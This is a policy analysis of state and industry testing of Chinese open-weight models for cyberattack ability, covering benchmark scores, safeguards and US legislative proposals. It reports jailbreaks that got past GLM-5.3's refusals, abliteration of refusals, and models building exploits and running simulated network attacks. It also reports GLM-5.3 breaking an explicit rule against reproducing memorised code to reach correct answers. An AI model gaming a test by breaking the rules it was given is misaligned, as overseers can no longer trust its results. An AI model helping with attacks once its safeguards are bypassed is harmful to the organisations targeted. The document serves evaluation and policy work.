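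A model that reached and triggered every flaw but got no further would score almost exactly K3's 32%. K3's actual results were surely less uniform, but it never gained full control, which is consistent with that pattern. On this benchmark, K3 scored below even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, though their scores come from CAISI's earlier report and may not be quite comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that report and 24.4% in the joint assessment, and the institutes did not explain the difference. Three points is small compared with the gap between K3 and the American models, but it is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

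K3's results were different on the simulated network, where it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation is easier than a real network because nobody is defending it, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the goal.

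With one success in ten attempts, K3's true completion rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. The Korean news site Digital Today reported that in the spring GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, and ten attempts each are too few to tell the two models' rates apart. So K3 may have been less than three months behind GPT-5.5 on this test, though it was much further behind the leaders on ExploitBench. If K3's rate is 10%, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

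The institutes estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. They did not state a lag in months. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the network.

### Access, and Moonshot's response

UK AISI and CAISI wrote that they ran a selective set of tests because of K3's hosting setup. K3's weights were not yet public, so the testers could not download them as CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2's. They most likely reached K3 through a service that Moonshot or a partner ran. That would explain the short list of tests, since Moonshot might have seen any private test questions. It would also mean that any filter on the service failed to stop the attacks.

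Neither institute mentioned any cooperation by Moonshot, contact with it before publication, or request that it change the model. Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the findings. It also didn't respond to Scientific American that week for *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), an article on its plans for the weights. The company then released the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

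There is no sign that the assessment changed the release, and it may not have given Moonshot much reason to change it. The institutes' first finding was that K3 performed "significantly below" the best American models, which a developer could easily take as permission to release. The finding on safeguards was a better reason to pause, but four days is not long enough to retrain a model of that size.

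### Two readings of the same scores

Shen presented the assessment as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. Three days earlier, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had drawn the opposite conclusion from UK AISI's estimate. He thought it showed a shrinking gap between a frontier that someone controls and a "lawless openly diffused frontier". Anthropic competes with Moonshot and keeps its weights private, so Clark has an interest in that conclusion, though UK AISI's numbers do support it.

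The gap to the best American model shows who is winning, but a hospital with an outdated network needs to know whether a freely available model can break in at all. K3 broke in once in ten tries in a simulation without defenders, and the hospital is no safer because another model succeeds seven times in ten.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general coding. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples. The theory is plausible but depends on an accusation. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, so the gap was not hard to narrow.

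UK AISI had said it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. That would have added the 70 short tasks and a result from the version people download. NIST updated the joint assessment on August 12 without marking the changes, and still described the tests as selective. By the end of October, UK AISI had listed no further K3 evaluation on its blog. By then Moonshot had announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had itself reduced the new model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

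## August to November 2026: Chinese developers test before releasing weights

On August 14, 2026, three weeks after the joint assessment of Kimi K3, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but withheld its weights. The company said it needed two more weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights around the end of the month. Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing cyberattack material from the model's training and accepting a lower hacking score. It published the weights on November 4.

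Both companies did this work while they still controlled every copy of their model, and they made some of it public.

### Z.ai's two weeks

During the delay, Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before using their strongest hacking models. Those companies can keep that rule for as long as they like, but Z.ai's restriction had no effect once the weights were public.

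Z.ai's two-week delay stands out for the reason the company gave, not for its length. Moonshot had planned to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model as a service, and it took 12 days with K3.1 Pro.

The hacking scores Z.ai published at the launch measure skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, up from 43.2% for the company's earlier GLM-5, and 54.4% on ExploitBench. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, a difference too small to mean much. For ExploitBench, according to the GLM-5.3 model card, Z.ai ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model had no web tools and could reach only a few sites needed for installing software, so that it could not look up answers. Z.ai kept the benchmark's limit of 300 rounds and used three "revisions" of each task, apparently three separate attempts. GLM-5.3 got credit for any milestone it reached in any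 of them.

Z.ai also tried the model on real software, working with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. By its count, GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and 1,097 of them were of medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). In one respect this is better evidence than a benchmark, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. But Z.ai chose the partners, and outsiders can confirm the total only as the maintainers of the 269 projects confirm the individual flaws.

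*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) calls this work red-teaming (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name). Red-teaming a model usually means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Here the testers used the model on other people's software, which shows what it could do for an attacker or a defender but not how easily a criminal could get it to help.

Measuring what Z.ai's two weeks of hardening changed would require refusal rates from before and after, and neither CyberGym nor ExploitBench provides them. Outsiders can measure refusals in the weights Z.ai released, but they don't have a copy from before the hardening to compare.

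GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The training that more than doubled its ExploitBench score therefore came after the base model was finished. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. With enough computing power and suitable training tasks, someone else could presumably have achieved part of the same improvement by further training the public GLM-5.2 weights.

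Z.ai also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller related model with 320 billion parameters. People had been using it on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own.

### Four scores on one benchmark

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on September 17, about three weeks after the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, notes that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency for information technology, later also tested the model on ExploitBench and compared its result with those of CAISI and Z.ai. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the figures in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

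| Tester | Attempts per flaw | Average milestones, out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first run | 1 | 0.61 | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, corrected run | 1 | 8.34 | 52.1% |
| Z.ai | 3, combined | about 8.70 | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 3, best one counts | about 9.8 | about 61% |

Counting the best of three attempts raises a score. If a model reaches 5, 5 and 16 milestones on a flaw, its best-of-three score is 16, while its average is 8.7. That probably explains part of the gap between CAISI and the Japanese institute. It can't explain the gap between CAISI and Z.ai, because Z.ai combined milestones from three attempts, which gives a score at least as high as taking the best one. CAISI apparently got better performance from GLM-5.3 than its developer did.

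In 2025 CAISI scored DeepSeek V3.1 lower on coding than DeepSeek did, so critics could suspect CAISI of underselling a rival. Here the higher score makes the model look more dangerous. It is also more useful to defenders, who need to know what a competent attacker could get from the model. CAISI's 61% is slightly above the 57.2% it reported in July for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, but the comparison is rough because CAISI may have counted attempts differently in July.

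In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute had expected GLM-5.3 to score higher, so it examined the logs. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that runs and scores an exploit, so even a working exploit would have earned no points. The institute then changed three settings in its test software. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, kept the reasoning it received in the model's context, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. Calls to the scoring tool rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose almost fourteenfold. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it could not tell how much each had contributed.

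The institute would have had less reason to distrust the 0.61 without Z.ai's score and the reports that GLM-5.3 was strong at hacking. When a developer has published nothing, a government testing its model lacks this check. CAISI had relied on the same kind of check for V4 Pro.

The Japanese institute also had to revise a conclusion. On October 2 it reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, based on a comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month. In the corrected tests, GLM-5.3 reached the top level, control over what the program does next, on eight flaws. GLM-5.2 reached it on none and Opus 4.8 on one. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or less than $17 per flaw.

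### From the test bench to a real browser

The Japanese institute warned that its result does not prove GLM-5.3 can break into a browser. ExploitBench runs V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, by itself, while a real browser has other defences, including a sandbox that confines an attacker who takes over the engine. The flaws it tests are also public, so the model's training data may have included the fixes, or even working exploits.

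Epoch AI answered part of the first doubt on October 29, one day before the Japanese report. It gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in the browser's source code but had not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim could trigger them with one click. That is about 60 times the Japanese institute's average cost per flaw on ExploitBench, which gives a rough idea of how much harder the complete job is, but it is still cheap for a criminal group. Open-source projects have to publish a fix before they can distribute it, and an attacker who can write an exploit in that interval doesn't need to find any new flaws.

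On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, according to Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, an article on a Spanish-language company blog. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but victims often take months to discover an intrusion, and investigators can rarely tell which model, if any, wrote the code. The Japanese institute cited reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud machines they had taken over.

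### Anthropic's test of the safeguards

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on September 29. The company competes with Z.ai, keeps its weights private, and had based its policy for Mythos Preview on a prediction that other models would soon have similar skills. The finding that GLM-5.3 was dangerous and poorly protected served Anthropic's commercial interests and confirmed its prediction.

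Anthropic found the two models nearly tied on skill. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. There were probably ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Two equally good models would differ by six or more about half the time, so the gap doesn't show that either is better. Trade journalists put the comparison in their headlines, including *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed's "claims" is more cautious than Abdullahi's "finds", but CAISI's ExploitBench score also supports the comparison.

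Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards by simulating attackers who used simple techniques to get past its refusals. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", although it acknowledged that defenders could use GLM-5.3 as well.

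As in CAISI's safeguard tests in July, Claude ran with Anthropic's filters and GLM-5.3 ran with none, so the result is weak evidence of which company trained its model to refuse more carefully. Only Anthropic could show this, by testing Claude with the filters off and publishing the result.

It is also unclear what the two weeks of hardening achieved. In July, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, even under jailbreak. Anthropic's results may differ because it used more effective techniques or different requests, or because GLM-5.3's refusals are weaker than GLM-5.2's despite the hardening. Anthropic's test can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include CAISI's requests. Running CAISI's July requests and jailbreaks on GLM-5.3 would help.

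### Irregular's attack scenarios

In October, Irregular ran a second outside test of misuse, using the officially released GLM-5.3 weights. The company had found in the summer that GLM-5.2 could not finish any of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. The October test used 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each one, a model has to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when an approach fails. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

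In the successful runs, GLM-5.3 started from a compromised application, reached internal services, and coordinated work across several machines. It wrote its own tools for extracting data and repaired them when they broke. "At least once" doesn't specify the success rate, which could be one in two attempts or one in 50. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) added that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

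GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 tasks. Irregular sells security testing and has no competing model, so its result is useful support for Anthropic's view of the safeguards, although Anthropic's testers had to get past refusals and Irregular's did not. CAISI had found in July that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit when the request gave no openly malicious purpose. Z.ai either did not try to change that behaviour or failed to, and it may well have wanted to keep it for legitimate security testers.

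Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and examined how it reached its answers. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It could compare the altered file with its memory of the original, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. The memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already worked out. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

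Blocking internet access, as Z.ai did for ExploitBench, doesn't prevent this. The result gives some reason to doubt high scores on any benchmark made from public code, including CyberGym, though it doesn't show how much of the 84.5% came from memory.

Irregular then forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. The model still repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to get the right answers. A test that checked only the answers would have recorded these attempts as successes. Irregular advised organisations to test how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

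This was one of the few outside tests of GLM-5.3 for misaligned behaviour. Of the things developers test for in-house, this was the one on which CAISI had published the least about Chinese models. The example is narrow, because the model broke a rule to score well on a test and harmed nobody. A developer can act on this sort of finding in training, by no longer rewarding answers that the model gets by breaking a rule, while a user who downloads the weights can only supervise the model more closely.

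### How far behind, again

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on October 16, reported that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The estimate was published before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro.

That would put GLM-5.3, at its launch, level with the closed models of January or February 2026. Anthropic put it close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only four months earlier, in April. Both estimates can be right, because Anthropic's comparison concerns building exploits for known flaws, while Epoch AI's index covers hacking more broadly. Irregular's result is closer to the longer estimate. The first closed model to make this kind of progress on Irregular's scenarios was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December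 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

UK AISI had estimated in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models. The July and October estimates don't show that the gap grew, because the two organisations used different tests and their ranges overlap. The threat can still increase while closed models stay about half a year ahead, and it rose a great deal between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

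### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model trained to hack less well

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. Removing it lowered the model's score on an in-house test of exploits from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, K3, scored 33%.

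This is a rare public example of in-house testing that led to a fix and a retest. Moonshot found that its model had a dangerous skill, changed the training, measured again and published both numbers. No outsider could have changed the training, and CAISI could at most have reported the 81% figure.

The change was modest, however. Moonshot's additional training had raised the score by 57.5 points, and removing the material lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who can try twice would more than make up for that. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time succeeds at least once in two attempts about 96% of the time.

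So much hacking skill may have survived Moonshot's filter because the model learned it from general coding training. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Exploits are programs, and a model that learns to plan long coding jobs, read unfamiliar code and diagnose failures probably learns most of what it needs to write them. Alternatively, the filter may have missed a lot of relevant material. If the first explanation is right, leaving out lessons on hacking isn't enough to keep a strong coding model from also being a strong hacking model.

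Removing training material is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Abliteration strips out refusals in an afternoon, but it can't add a skill the model never learned. To get the missing points back, someone would have to train K3.1 Pro further on hacking tasks, and few criminals have the hardware to train a model of nearly three trillion parameters. Leaving a skill out is therefore one of the more durable protections for open weights, even if Moonshot's version was weak.

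Outsiders can run their own exploit tests on the released weights, but they can't check the 90.5% because Moonshot has not released that version. They also can't properly judge the 81% without the in-house test and a description of what Moonshot counted as cyberattack material. The 33% for K3 is close to the 32% that UK AISI and CAISI measured for K3 on ExploitBench in July. If the two tests are about equally hard, K3.1 Pro would be roughly level with the best American models of the summer, which scored 76% to 78% on ExploitBench. One matching pair of scores is weak evidence that the tests are equally hard, and the comparison is important enough to need an independent measurement on a shared benchmark. The institutes' July results don't cover Moonshot's current leading model, which by the company's own numbers is far better at writing exploits than the one they tested.

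### What prompted the developers

The companies said their own results worried them, and that is the best-supported explanation. Z.ai wrote in its model card that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. Moonshot tied its decision to misuse. Developers don't always give their real reasons, but both companies had seen their model's scores rise steeply within about three months. A company that had just measured 90.5% on its own exploit test would have had an obvious reason to act.

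Government findings may have contributed. NIST published CAISI's mixed verdict on GLM-5.2's safeguards four weeks before Z.ai announced its delay, and the joint assessment of K3 came three months before K3.1 Pro. The timing is the only real evidence of influence, though, and the newer models' results are not what one would expect if the companies had been addressing the institutes' criticisms. GLM-5.3 still refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, and K3.1 Pro was much better at exploits than K3, which the institutes had warned about.

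Commercial motives are easier to see at Z.ai. Its shares had risen more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, according to KrASIA, and warning that a model is too good at hacking to release at once also advertises the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taught customers to associate restricted access with the strongest models. If Z.ai hoped to impress investors, it failed on the day of the warning, when its shares fell 3.6%. Moonshot's case looks different, because it announced that it had reduced its model's hacking skill, which a company trying to sell that skill would not do. It may have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments, especially after the reaction to GLM-5.3 in September.

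No American rule required either step. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for hacking risk but did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web. The congressional report that attacked American companies' use of Chinese models came out on November 20, after both releases.

Chinese regulation is the hardest explanation to assess. The draft Shanghai standard would require developers to evaluate cyberattack risks, and hacking is the risk Z.ai and Moonshot chose to discuss. But the standard was a draft, neither company has its headquarters in Shanghai, and the Future of Life Institute had found no binding national equivalent in June. Officials in Beijing could have privately asked either company to be careful, but there is no public evidence that they did.

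## June to December 2026: proposals for routine state testing

Until mid-2026, CAISI decided for itself which Chinese models to test, what to test them for and when to publish. From June, a think-tank analyst and several members of Congress proposed making the testing routine, with a deadline, a list of developers or a legal duty to report.

### Who uses the results

The most visible users of CAISI's results are people in Washington who want tighter limits on Chinese AI. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's hijacking ratio of 12 in its opening summary. It applied the ratio in the present tense to DeepSeek's agents in general, although the figure came from R1-0528, a year-old model that DeepSeek had replaced several times. It also repeated CAISI's finding that an American model cost 35% less, but named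 R1 as the DeepSeek model in the comparison when CAISI had used V3.1. By then CAISI had found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on most benchmarks.

People keep citing old results partly because no newer ones replace them. CAISI published no hijacking test of V4 Pro when the model came out, so anyone who wanted a hijacking result that spring had to use one from 2025. This is one of the better arguments for testing every release on the same subjects.

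In August, Remler returned to the subject in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026) and called the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". He cited a DeepSeek model that had agreed to all of CAISI's hacking and fraud requests, including ones about taking over webcams and running romance scams. A month earlier, CAISI had reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

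In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). CAISI's results give the ban some support, since GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested. But the ban covers DeepSeek's app, its paid service and every version of its weights, and CAISI had tested only some of the weights.

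There is much less evidence that buyers use the results. Chinese models' share of American companies' traffic on OpenRouter rose at least sixfold in the year after the summer of 2025, while CAISI was publishing its warnings. Some of those companies may have read the reports and judged the risks manageable. House investigators looking into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, reviewed internal evaluation records, so at least some adopters test models themselves.

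### The 72-hour proposal

Remler's main recommendation is that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of every major Chinese release within 72 hours. The assessments would cover new model families and significant upgrades, such as the step from R1 to R1-0528, from at least seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. Commerce would announce in advance which systems it planned to test.

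CAISI would use a standard set of tests, developed with the Defense, Energy and State departments, covering at least hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. It would publish unclassified results within 72 hours and give officials any classified results within 96 hours. Remler thinks the legal authority already exists and that a directive from the commerce secretary would make these deadlines binding. He asks Congress for $10 million to $20 million a year for this work alone.

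He argued that companies start adopting a model as soon as it appears, so even a quick, preliminary assessment is better than none. He complained that Commerce had published its three assessments to date weeks or months after finishing the evaluations. That can't be true of V4 Pro, because CAISI published its report about a week after DeepSeek released the model.

Remler also wants the tests to measure whether a model has crossed a particular threshold, such as running a cyberattack without help, rather than how many months it lags behind American models. He argues that policymakers need to know the former, and that a lag in months makes them complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A fixed threshold would also suit a short deadline, because CAISI would not have to rerun a set of American models for comparison.

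The workload would be heavy. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.1 by the end of March, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. If all seven developers released four such models a year, CAISI would have to publish 28 reports a year, or one about every 13 days. It published six in the year starting with the DeepSeek report of September 2025.

### How long CAISI took

None of those six reports would have met the deadline.

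| Newest model tested | Public could first use it | CAISI published | Days | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | September 30 | 40 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political answers |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12 | 36 | Ability, political answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | May 1 | About 7 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17 | 31 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards, biology |
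| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23 | 7 | Hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17 | 34 | Hacking |

The two fastest reports took more than twice as long as Remler would allow, and neither included the hijacking, jailbreak and censorship tests he considers the minimum. Only the DeepSeek report of September 2025 had all three, and it came out 40 days after the release of V3.1. The breadth of testing doesn't fully explain the delays, because the GLM-5.3 report covered only hacking and still took 34 days, or about three weeks from the release of the weights.

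The GLM-5.2 assessment is the only one with a known completion date. CAISI finished it on July 8, after 22 days, and published it nine days later. The wait for publication alone was three times as long as the whole process would take under Remler's proposal. Some of that wait was probably for official review, which an order from the commerce secretary could shorten.

Rushed testing also risks publishing mistakes. Japan's AI Safety Institute first got a very low ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, and discovered only after examining the logs that its own test settings were the cause. Under a three-day deadline, it might have announced that GLM-5.3 was poor at hacking. A later correction might not have undone the mistake, since people were still quoting the first DeepSeek ratio nine months later.

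A deadline would be most useful when a developer offers a model as a service before releasing its weights. Moonshot and Z.ai each left about 11 days to two weeks between the two steps in 2026. A report on day three could reach the developer while it still controlled every copy. But CAISI would have to test through the developer's service, as it apparently did with K3, and would reveal its private test questions to the developer.

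A reasonable compromise would be for CAISI to publish a short, clearly preliminary notice based on tests it keeps ready, then a full report within a month. Remler's proposal would allow this, though he sets no deadline for a second report.

### CAISI's money, staff and independence

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Remler's request for the China work alone is one to two times the center's entire appropriation. The main constraint is probably a shortage of people who can write private tests, notice when a result looks wrong and explain it to the public, rather than computing. Running GLM-5.3 through ExploitBench cost the Japanese institute less than $700.

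In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules on hiring and pay. Obernolte also proposed removing that cap, but withdrew the proposal.

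Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described CAISI as "tiny" and said it still had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House. If this continues, a deadline for public reports would not solve the problem, since the center could test every model on time and still publish nothing.

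Obernolte's bill would not prevent this, because it would require the center to evaluate systems from "foreign adversary" countries but leave publication to the director's judgment. A second bill, by Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, would require Commerce to publish its findings. Evans's bill passed a House subcommittee on September 1, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

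Evans's bill would also fill two gaps in CAISI's work so far. It would have Commerce assess safeguards and threats involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and compare the Chinese models with American open models. CAISI's September 2025 comparison included only one American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. But the bill also instructs Commerce to promote American open models, so the department would be evaluating competitors of the models it was supposed to promote.

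### The September advisory

Some of the government's knowledge about Chinese models comes from sources other than testing. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

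The agencies alleged that the companies did this by reaching American models through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also listed the American models that each of several companies had copied.

No one could learn this by running the weights. But outsiders can't easily check the advisory, and part of it is inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on data it had extracted between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5 that September, many months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but both launches also came after the extraction period they gave.

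They advised American AI companies to detect suspicious use, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A business deciding whether to run Kimi K3 would learn little from this about how the model behaves. Altering answers could even make the model's behaviour harder to predict, because the degraded answers might end up in the training data of models that American companies later download.

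### The House chairmen's report

On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, published the results of a joint investigation they began in April. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) covers the use of Chinese open-weight models in American consumer products. The chairmen compared these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove.

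The report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, relied on both government and commercial tests, citing NIST's judgment that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking and Anthropic's finding that the model came close to Mythos Preview. It concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That conclusion holds for building exploits but is doubtful for hacking as a whole, where Epoch AI had estimated in October that the lag was six to seven months.

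The fifth finding matters most for testing: the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Earlier evidence supports this. CrowdStrike had to combine coding with politics to find the weakness in DeepSeek's code, and Irregular had to read GLM-5.3's reasoning to catch it breaking a rule. Ordinary tests miss things in American models too, but testers have more information about those models because their developers keep training records and sometimes share them.

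If the chairmen are right, good test results can't clear a Chinese model for sensitive work. That helps explain why they recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The bar would apply regardless of a model's test scores. They also recommended evaluating Chinese models systematically, but under such a bar the evaluations could only add restrictions or warn private buyers, not exempt a model.

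The bar would be difficult to enforce because, as the chairmen acknowledged, anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. They therefore proposed an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product) and a standard for tracing where models come from. The list would depend on honest suppliers, since nobody can reliably identify which model every modified version came from.

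A bar on buying a model also does not protect against attackers who use it. The chairmen pointed to South Korea, where hackers breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cited, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Knowing how well such models can attack a network might have helped the banks prepare.

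### Can a state test stand in for the developer's?

Supporters of state testing first argue that governments are independent. A government has no model to sell, and it can test open-weight models and publish the results without anyone's permission.

CAISI is independent of Moonshot and Z.ai but not of the US government. Obernolte's bill would make supporting continued American leadership in AI one of the center's activities, and CAISI's staff now report to the White House. Having several governments run the same test would do more to make the results credible than another promise of neutrality. CAISI, UK AISI and Japan's institute have already tested some of the same models on ExploitBench, and the Japanese result for GLM-5.3 broadly supported CAISI's. Remler proposes a common test protocol for a group of American allies, which would make such comparisons easier but would not persuade anyone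 who distrusts the whole group.

A government can also use secret information. Remler wants the Energy Department's national laboratories to run classified tests, because public benchmarks can't measure how well a model would help with military planning or the design of a biological weapon. A private developer usually can't write such tests alone, so the state would be doing more than replacing the developer's own testing. But the public would see only a summary or a risk rating, and would have to trust it.

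A disadvantage of testing without the developer's consent is that the tester gets none of the internal material a cooperating developer could provide. Obernolte's bill would set up voluntary testing agreements but exclude companies located in an adversary country. The center's power to share information and collaborate with similar institutes would not extend to those in adversary countries either. If Moonshot offered CAISI an early copy of its next model, the bill would provide no process for accepting it. CAISI's main way of telling a Chinese developer about a fault would be to publish it, which would also inform attackers.

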